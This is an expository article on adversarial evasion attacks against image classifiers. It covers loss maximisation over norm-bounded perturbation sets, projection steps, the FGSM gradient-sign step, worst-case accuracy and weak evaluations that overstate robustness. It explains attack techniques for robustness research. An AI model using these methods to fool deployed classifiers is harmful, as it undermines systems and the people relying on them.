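# Adversarial attacks at test time as loss maximisation over a set of allowed perturbations

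## What a worst-case accuracy test measures

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives the wrong answer. In the best-known case, a faint pattern of pixel changes that a person would not notice makes the model name the wrong object in a photograph. A worst-case accuracy test measures how often a model stays correct when an attacker may make any change that a stated rule allows.

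*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", compared adversarial changes with random noise on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made the network misread every digit in its training set. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the digits. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and an attacker has to search for a harmful direction.

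### The classifier and its input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns one score, called a logit, for each of K classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The symbol θ stands for all the model's parameters, which in a neural network are its weights. To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This operation, the softmax, keeps the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable.

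A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how poorly the output matches the correct label y. For classifiers, it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights θ. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves the weights the opposite way. An attack needs the gradient with respect to the input x instead. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) treats the loss as a function of x alone, with θ and y fixed, and points out that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients in neural networks, computes this gradient efficiently too. For an image, the gradient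 has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased.

### The maximisation problem

The attacker's task is then an optimisation problem:

**maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S**

Here x is one unchanged test input and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, with one change for each coordinate. The perturbation set S contains every δ that the rules permit. A common rule for images lets each pixel value change by at most a small amount ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker can vary only δ. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that the attacker can solve the problem for each input separately.

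*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents this as ordinary supervised learning, except that the parameters θ stay fixed and the input changes. Because θ is fixed, the attack targets a finished model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model at deployment, from poisoning attacks, which change what the model learns through control of some of the training data, the labels, the parameters or the training code. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and looks for inputs on which it already fails.

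The attacker must know the model's weights to compute the input gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term white-box access for complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, though some can send the model queries and read the answers. Testers usually grant white-box access even where a real attacker might not have it. One reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows how it works. The principle allows a small secret, such as random numbers that the model draws afresh for each prediction, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. White-box testing also saves work, because a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same S, while the reverse does not hold.

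### Clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Worst-case accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every δ in S. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) gives this definition for its public leaderboard of image classifiers. It counts a perturbation δ as successful if δ is in S and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y. A single successful perturbation makes the input count as misclassified, even if all the others fail.

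S normally contains δ = 0, so an input the model gets wrong without an attack counts as wrong in both clean and worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the difference between them is the accuracy gap. The definition also assumes that y stays the correct label under every perturbation in S. If S allowed an attacker to redraw a 3 as a 7, the test would count the model's answer of 7 as an error even though it was correct.

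### Why the search uses a loss

Both accuracies are calculated from predicted labels, not from the loss. The attacker wants a wrong label but maximises L as a substitute, because the error on a single input is either 0 or 1 and a slight change in δ almost always leaves it unchanged. The error's gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and gives the search no direction. The cross-entropy changes smoothly, so its gradient can guide the search. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes the loss as a differentiable surrogate for misclassification.

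However, a high loss does not guarantee a wrong label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a pair of outputs. In one version with 1,000 classes, the first output gives the correct class a probability of 0.0011, one rival 0.0009 and each of the other 998 classes 0.001. The label is right, although the cross-entropy loss is 6.8. The second output gives the correct class 0.4999 and a rival 0.5001, so the label is wrong even though the loss is only 0.69. An attacker who could reach either output and maximised the cross-entropy would choose the first and miss the adversarial example.

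When the loss is between ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln K, where K is the number of classes, it does not determine whether the predicted label is right. Below ln 2, the correct class holds more than half of the probability, so the label must be right. Above ln K, the correct class holds less than an equal share, so some other class has a higher probability and the label must be wrong. With two classes, the limits coincide and there is no uncertain range. With ten classes, the range runs from 0.69 to 2.3, and with 1,000 classes it extends to 6.9.

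Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to maximising the loss rather than minimising it. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a change in the base of the logarithm, so lowering it in training also limits the error. Raising it in an attack does not guarantee an error, and even the exact maximiser of the loss may leave the label correct. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument. The argument establishes that this failure is possible, but experiments are needed to find how often it occurs in trained networks.

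The same paper shows that there is a smooth target without this defect. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means misclassification. An input has an adversarial example if its lowest margin over S is negative, and none if it is positive. The attacker can look for the lowest margin by solving K − 1 smooth problems, one for each wrong class. The equivalence holds for the true lowest margin, which a gradient search on a neural network may not find.

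The tester uses the loss only to guide the search for δ. When the search ends, the tester runs the model on x + δ and records the predicted label. A badly chosen loss can therefore make the search miss adversarial examples, but it cannot create false ones.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images and an attack leaves the model with wrong labels on 300 of them, including those it misclassifies without the attack. The tester has a specific δ for each of the 300, and anyone can check that it lies in S and that the label is wrong. Worst-case accuracy on this test set is therefore at most 70%. The tester knows only that one search, with one loss and a limited number of steps, found no adversarial examples for the other 700 images. If the search missed adversarial examples for 100 of them, the true worst-case accuracy is 60%.

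Measured robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a particular attack fails to break, and it is always an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the average loss under a particular attack is a downward-biased estimate of the worst-case loss. More test images reduce the random error of both estimates, but the bias shrinks only when the attack's search for perturbations improves.

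Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure. Croce and colleagues cite results showing that exact computation is NP-hard for the usual perturbation sets, even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. Certified methods, which prove that no δ in S changes the correct label, give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, but this bound is often well below the true value.

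The bias can be large. Uesato and colleagues re-examined several published defences with stronger attacks. PixelDefend, a defence for classifiers of the small CIFAR-10 photographs, had a measured robust accuracy of 75% under the kind of attack its inventors had used, but below 10% under the stronger attack. A denoising defence for the larger ImageNet photographs went from 75% to zero. The models and perturbation sets were the same, so the adversarial examples already existed when the weaker attacks missed them. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. A high score can mean that a model has few adversarial examples or that it has many the attack cannot find, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

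For this reason Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal". A defender has to show that no attack works, and no list of failed attacks, however long, can show that. The RobustBench leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) ranks as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, reports both the result of a fixed group of attacks and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. In 2021 its top CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a measured robust accuracy of 66.58%, which an additional attack had already lowered to 66.56%. Later attacks can lower such a figure further but cannot raise it.

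### From Wald to the min-max formula

Judging a decision by its worst outcome is older than machine learning. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published work on decision functions that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation applies the same idea to problems with uncertain data. Shaham and colleagues illustrate it with a linear programme, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with coefficients that are not known exactly. The planner assumes that the coefficients lie somewhere in an "uncertainty set" and picks the solution whose worst case within that set is best. The perturbation set S serves as the uncertainty set for a single input. Min-max methods were used in machine learning by 2006, when Globerson and Roweis studied classifiers that must cope with the deletion of input features at test time.

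Two groups studied the attack itself in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented that year, allowed the attacker to alter test data but not training data. Their attacker used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score for "malicious" within a maximum distance of the original sample, and returned to the boundary of the allowed region whenever a step went outside it. They tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. Szegedy and colleagues, working on deep networks for images, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, whereas the formula above maximises the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

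In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defined adversarial examples as inputs altered by small, intentionally worst-case perturbations and gave a fast way to compute them. Huang et al. (2015) and Shaham et al. (2015) each formulated training as a contest in which an adversary perturbs every data point to raise the loss and the learner adjusts the weights to lower it. Both groups approximated the adversary's perturbations by linearising the model or its loss.

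Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trace their formulation back to Wald, put attack and defence into one expression:

**min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

The symbol E denotes the average over inputs and labels from the data distribution. The inner part is the attack, which Mądry and colleagues call the inner maximisation. They interpreted earlier attacks as different ways of approximating it, and argued from experiments that repeated gradient steps approximate it well. The outer part is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under attack. This procedure is called adversarial training. Ordinary training has no inner maximisation and minimises the average loss on unchanged data, so its objective does not reward a model for withstanding attacks.

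To test a finished model, the tester fixes θ, which removes the outer minimum, and replaces the data distribution with a test set and L with the 0-or-1 error. The average of the inner maximum is then the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies under at least one perturbation in S, which is one minus the worst-case accuracy.

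## Choosing the set of allowed perturbations

A tester has to choose the perturbation set S before running any attack, because worst-case accuracy is undefined without it. For images, S is usually a norm ball. A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ as a single number, and the ball of radius ε contains every δ of size ε or less. Norms differ in how they combine the changes to individual pixel values.

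### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change it makes to any one value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε may change every value in the image by up to ε, which produces a faint pattern across the whole picture.

The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Under a limit on this norm, the attacker can make small changes across the whole image or larger changes in one region. Because the changes are squared, one large change to a single value adds more to the norm than several small changes of the same total size.

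The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Changing one value by 0.5 gives the same norm as changing fifty values by 0.01 each, so the attacker can concentrate on the few values that most affect the model's output without increasing the norm.

The ℓ0 "norm" of δ is the number of values it changes. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged. Bounding it limits how many values the attacker can change but not by how much, so a few pixels can take any colour. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts whole pixels, so changing all three values of a pixel counts the same as changing one.

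*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations as sparse for ℓ0 and increasingly dense for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, in that order.

### The usual budgets

For the RobustBench leaderboards, Croce and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes. On ImageNet they use 4/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) list the reference values for the other norms as well in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

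| Set | What ε limits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to one value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 12 | 40 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed values or pixels | no settled value | no settled value |

Budgets such as 8/255 are written as fractions because computers store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move up or down by up to eight steps. An attack usually works with real numbers and has to round its result before saving it as an ordinary image file. Rounding cannot push a change past eight steps, but it can occasionally undo the misclassification.

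Testers can easily apply the budget on the wrong scale. Many networks take standardised inputs, which the software produces by subtracting a mean from the original values and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the original scale becomes about 0.125 on the standardised scale, and a tester who forgets to convert it searches a set only a quarter as wide as intended. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) tests classifiers of financial images with budgets of at most 1/255. It always states the budget on the 0-to-1 scale and converts it for the attack.

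Nobody has derived the standard numbers from a principle. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier papers, which aimed to keep the true label the same everywhere in S. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for a rigorous justification, found none, and suspect that the choices are "purely empirical". They note that the same aim would support other values too. There is some evidence that 8/255 is small, since *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that perturbations to scanned ballot marks were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. But being imperceptible is a stricter requirement than leaving the label unchanged, because people can read a ballot through plenty of visible noise.

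### The geometry of a small image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 numbers, so δ is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube in that space. At a corner of the cube every value has changed by the full 8/255, and the ℓ2 distance from the centre is

**√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74**

Neither the ℓ∞ set nor the ℓ2 set contains the other. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ limit gives a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget who changes all the values equally can move each by only 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps. The same attacker can instead change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

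The ℓ1 budget of 12 is larger than these numbers, but it only lets the attacker change every value by one brightness step or turn four black pixels white. A corner of the 8/255 cube has an ℓ1 norm of 96, eight times that budget.

A model can be robust to one set of perturbations but not to another. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with ℓ∞ perturbations and measured a robust accuracy of 66.5% under the standard ℓ∞ budget, 64.2% under the ℓ2 budget and 9.1% under the ℓ1 budget. A claim of robustness therefore applies only to the stated set. Carlini and colleagues note that an adversarial example an attacker finds outside that set may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the defence's claim.

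### Returning to the set after a step

Attacks that follow the gradient often step outside S and have to come back. Projection is the operation that replaces a point with the nearest point of S, measured by straight-line distance. Suppose a step has produced a perturbation w. For the ℓ∞ ball, projection cuts each coordinate back to the limit separately:

**δᵢ = min(ε, max(−ε, wᵢ))**

For the ℓ2 ball, it shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction:

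**δ = w × min(1, ε / ‖w‖₂)**

The perturbed input x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1, so the allowed set is the part of the ball that lies inside this box. With ℓ∞, both limits apply to each coordinate separately, so they combine into a single interval for δᵢ, from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). If ε = 0.031, a pixel value of 0.99 can rise by only 0.01 but can still fall by 0.031. Clipping to the ball and the box, in either order, gives the exact projection onto the allowed set.

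With ℓ2, the order of projecting onto the ball and clipping the pixel values matters. Liang and colleagues prove that doing one after the other always gives an allowed point, but not always the nearest one. For example, take an image with two pixel values, x = (0.9, 0.5), a limit ε = 0.5 and a proposed perturbation w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto the ball halves w to (0.3, 0.4). The first pixel value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping then gives (0.1, 0.4). This has length 0.41, which is below the limit, and the nearest allowed point is (0.1, 0.49). Clipping first and projecting second gives (0.098, 0.490), which is almost exact. Liang and colleagues also found this order much more accurate in practice, and AutoAttack, the standard group of attacks, uses it.

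The box matters most for ℓ1, because a budget of 12 is far larger than the range of a single pixel value. The tips of the ℓ1 ball, where one value takes the entire change, are therefore not valid images. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that earlier ℓ1 attacks, which projected onto the ball and then clipped, could not reach some parts of the allowed set. Their exact projection shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, and caps each change where the pixel value reaches the edge of its valid range. It chooses the amount of shrinkage so that the changes total ε. This takes essentially no longer than the inexact version. On two CIFAR-10 models, it improved nearly every attack they tried, so the inexact projection had made models look more robust than they were. Attacks still project onto the ball and box together, for instance in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated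 Perturbations?* (2026).

### When the set is too large

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, every value is within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 or more can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its worst-case accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. This limit comes from the choice of perturbation set and applies to every classifier. Carlini and colleagues use this argument to identify faulty evaluations, because any paper that reports better accuracy than random guessing at that budget has a broken attack.

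An ℓ∞ bound well below 0.5 can already be too large, depending on the images. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read handwritten MNIST digits under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs completely unrecognisable. For ℓ2, the distance to a real image of another class gives a useful upper limit. In MNIST, the median distance from a digit to the most similar digit with a different label is below 9, so a claim that a classifier typically withstands ℓ2 perturbations larger than 9 cannot be right.

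### The smallest perturbation that causes an error

Instead of maximising the loss within a fixed budget, the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, much as Szegedy and colleagues did. This is the minimum-norm problem:

**minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the predicted label of x + δ is not y, and x + δ is a valid image**

We define r(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model misclassify x, with r(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong on x. The model classifies x correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less exactly when r(x) > ε. For every budget ε, the worst-case accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs with r(x) > ε.

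Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x, and suppose five test images have r(x) equal to 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 in the ℓ∞ norm. Clean accuracy is 80%. Worst-case accuracy is 60% at a budget of ε = 4/255 (0.016), 40% at 8/255 (0.031) and zero at 16/255 (0.063). The tester can draw the whole curve of accuracy against ε by sorting the five distances. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester would have to repeat the search for each ε, or estimate r(x) for each image by binary search over ε.

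The minimum-norm problem is no easier to solve exactly, because its constraint requires the image to be misclassified, and the region of misclassified images has a complicated shape. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point, finds the closest point on that flat surface within the pixel limits, and repeats. Any perturbation found this way is at least as large as the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. The excess can be considerable. For 88 CIFAR-10 images, Liang and colleagues obtained an average ℓ1 distance of 13.9 with this attack and 12.0 with their own solver.

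In those experiments, the average ℓ∞ distance was about 0.030, close to the standard budget of 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.022. Some images failed at a small fraction of that budget and others withstood much larger perturbations, but a test at 8/255 shows only whether each image's distance is above or below the budget. Liang and colleagues conclude that r(x) is the better measure of robustness, partly because it identifies the inputs on which a model is most fragile.

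A network's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation can only fall or stay level as ε grows, since a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, however, one network's measured accuracy rose from zero at ε = 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. It rose because the attack at 255/255 failed to find perturbations that were already allowed at 64/255.

### Rankings that depend on ε

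Which of two models is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported a defence that was more robust than a standard adversarially trained model at ε = 0.05 but less robust at ε = 0.15.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested how often the ranking of defences changes with the perturbation budget. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet at ten different budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, but the first model fell behind at larger budgets.

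The standard ℓ∞ leaderboards still have value despite these results, though the ℓ2 rankings look much less reliable. The ℓ∞ rankings should change somewhat at small budgets, because they approach a ranking by clean accuracy as ε approaches zero. Beyond the standard budget, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed.

To avoid picking one ε, Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the whole curve, which they measure with a purpose-built group of minimum-norm attacks. This area gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where even the most robust model for each image has failed. A user who cares about very small perturbations may reasonably prefer the model with the smaller area, and Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application.

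### Sets that are not norm balls

Many harmless changes to an image are large in every norm. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left alters almost every value, but hardly anyone would notice. The tester can cover such changes by defining S through a transformation. For rotations and shifts, the attacker chooses one angle and two distances, so the search has three dimensions instead of thousands. Trying every whole degree from −30 to 30 with every whole-pixel shift of up to three pixels in either direction along each axis means testing 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 images. Carlini and colleagues recommend such brute-force tests because they don't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't make them fail. The search finds the exact maximum loss over the listed angles and shifts, but doesn't cover those in between.

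A patch attack lets the attacker change pixels in any way, but only inside a small region, like a sticker on an object. For a fixed position, projection sets the changes outside the patch to zero and clips the pixels inside it to valid values. If the attacker can also choose the position, the attack must search over positions too, and a 5 × 5 patch can sit in 784 places on a CIFAR-10 image.

Researchers have also tried to measure distance as people perceive it, for example by comparing the internal activations that two images produce in a separate neural network. These distances have no projection formula, so attacks have to rely on approximations. Liang and colleagues tested several such attacks on ImageNet images and found that 73.8% of one attack's final results were outside the allowed set. The budget proposed in earlier work was also far too large, since all 85 images they examined had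 an adversarial example at a much smaller perceptual distance.

Text is different because its changes are discrete. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and backpropagation gives a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along the gradient leads to a list that matches no word. Moving to the nearest real word may bring back the original or change the meaning of the sentence. The attacker therefore has to search among substitutions, using the gradient at most to guide the search. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten acceptable substitutes, there are 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰, so S is finite but far too large to check one by one. Computer programs present the same difficulty, and the altered program must also still work.

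### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that norm balls describe no real attacker. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as their motive, then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need altered inputs to be indistinguishable from the originals. They found no compelling case. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over.

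They also objected that norms are a poor measure of how similar images look to people. Shifting an image by one pixel, for example, is an invisible change with a large norm, and images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged. Raising ε does not help, because the larger ball also includes more images that look plainly different.

To show what the norm ball leaves out, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which no attack had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The digits remained easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries. The background changes were so large that a norm ball wide enough to include them would also have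 included images of other digits, so improving norm-ball robustness could not be expected to stop this attack.

Carlini and colleagues concede much of this. They call the norm-ball model "highly limited" and agree that passing the test does not imply safety against realistic attackers. They defend the test because it is precise, so others can check or refute a claim, and because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the critique and the reply, helped introduce the norm-ball test in 2014 as a toy problem, in the hope that its solutions would carry over to harder ones, which Gilmer and colleagues say has not happened.

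The argument that robustness over a norm ball is necessary for security is sound when the real attacker's options include the ball. Someone who uploads a video file can change its pixels in any way, including very slightly, so worst-case accuracy against that person cannot be higher than worst-case accuracy over the ball. The argument is weaker for an attacker who alters physical objects. A camera captures a sticker on a road sign at varying angles and in varying light, so the attacker cannot set each pixel value to within a few brightness steps. A model might fail the norm-ball test and still be hard to fool with a sticker.

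Perceptual distances have not yet solved the problem of choosing the set. Liang and colleagues tested a model trained on perceptual perturbations in the hope of protecting it against all kinds of attack, and an ℓ1 attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Norm balls also have a practical advantage, which Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge for research without a security motive. If ε is small enough, every image in the ball has the same label as the original, so a program can score any number of altered images without a person labelling them. No program can reliably decide which images belong to a set such as "all images that still show the same cat".

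## Taking a single gradient step

The fastest way to search S is to compute the input gradient once and take one step as large as S allows. The best step depends on the norm that defines S.

### The best step for each norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at the unchanged input x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

**L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g · δ**

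The dot product g · δ multiplies each entry of g by the change in the same coordinate and adds the results. The other term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g · δ as large as possible.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the others. Coordinate i contributes most when its change has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best step is therefore

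**δ = ε × sign(g)**

and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this step in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

An ℓ2 budget limits only the Euclidean length of δ, so the attacker moves the full distance ε in the direction of the gradient g. The step is δ = ε × g / ‖g‖₂, and the predicted increase in loss is ε‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, and the predicted increase is ε‖g‖∞.

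In all three cases, the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of g is the largest value that g · δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

If the loss gradient is (3, −1, 0.5) and the budget is 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted increase in loss of 0.45. The ℓ2 step is about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016), with a predicted increase of 0.32, and the ℓ1 step is (0.1, 0, 0), with a predicted increase of 0.30. FGSM, which takes the ℓ∞ step, moves the third value as far as the first, although the third has only a sixth of the effect, because under ℓ∞ changing one value does not reduce how far the others can move.

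The FGSM step still maximises the linear approximation of the loss after clipping to valid pixel values, but the ℓ2 step may not.

### The exact answer for a linear model

A linear two-class model computes one score, w · x + b, for an input x, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If y is the correct label, the margin is y(w · x + b), and a negative margin again means the model misclassifies x.

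A perturbation δ changes this margin by y(w · δ). The attacker lowers it most by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of y × wᵢ, so the worst-case margin is

**y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖₁**

This formula is exact, except that it ignores the limits on pixel values. The usual loss for such a model, log(1 + exp(−margin)), rises whenever the margin falls, so the δ that minimises the margin also maximises the loss. FGSM finds this δ in one step because the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of y × w. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) derives the corresponding result for an ℓ2 budget, with ε‖w‖₂ in place of ε‖w‖₁. The formula for the adversarial loss printed in the 2014 paper is correct only for y = +1.

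Suppose that a linear model takes a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, that every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 8/255. Then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and the attacker can lower the margin by

**30.72 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96**

An image with a clean margin of 0.80 ends up with a margin of −0.16, so it is misclassified. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that can cause this has size 0.80 / 30.72 ≈ 0.026, or about 6.6 brightness steps.

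Now suppose each value moves by the same 8/255, but up or down at random. Each change still shifts the margin by about 0.0003, but most of the shifts cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the total shift is about √3072 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.017. The attacker's changes all shift the margin in the same direction, so they add up to 3,072 times the single shift, which is 3072 / √3072 = √3072 ≈ 55 times the typical random total.

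A perturbation with random signs would need a budget of about 1.4, more than the whole range of a pixel value, to typically shift the margin by 0.80.

In general, the ratio is ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. With 3,072 inputs, it reaches its maximum of √3072 only if all the weights have the same magnitude, and it falls to 1 if only one weight is nonzero. For weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, it is about 44.

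### The linearity explanation

After Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, researchers speculated that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour with many inputs is enough to cause them. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attacker can change the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Modern networks also consist largely of linear or nearly linear parts, because these are easier to train.

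"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests FGSM on several models. A linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits. A step computed from a linear approximation can therefore greatly increase the error of a nonlinear model.

Their experiments with random noise also fit the cancellation argument. They trained the same kind of network on images with each pixel value randomly raised or lowered by ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

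The εmn formula exaggerates the effect of image size if m shrinks as n grows. The usual way of setting a network's initial weights makes them smaller when there are more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures at initialisation, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as the square root of the number of inputs. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the predicted gain from FGSM at a given ε is about seven times as large. The proof covers untrained networks, and training can change the gradient considerably.

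These results establish that linear behaviour is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it accounts for all of them. FGSM's success shows only that perturbing the input according to the signs of the gradient is often enough to cause an error.

### Where the approximation fails

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so g describes the loss reliably only close to x. For a smooth loss, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives the main part of the error:

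**L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ**

The matrix H contains the second derivatives, which give how fast each gradient entry changes. Doubling δ doubles the linear term but quadruples the quadratic term. FGSM always moves to a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, as far from x as the budget allows, where the linear approximation is usually least accurate.

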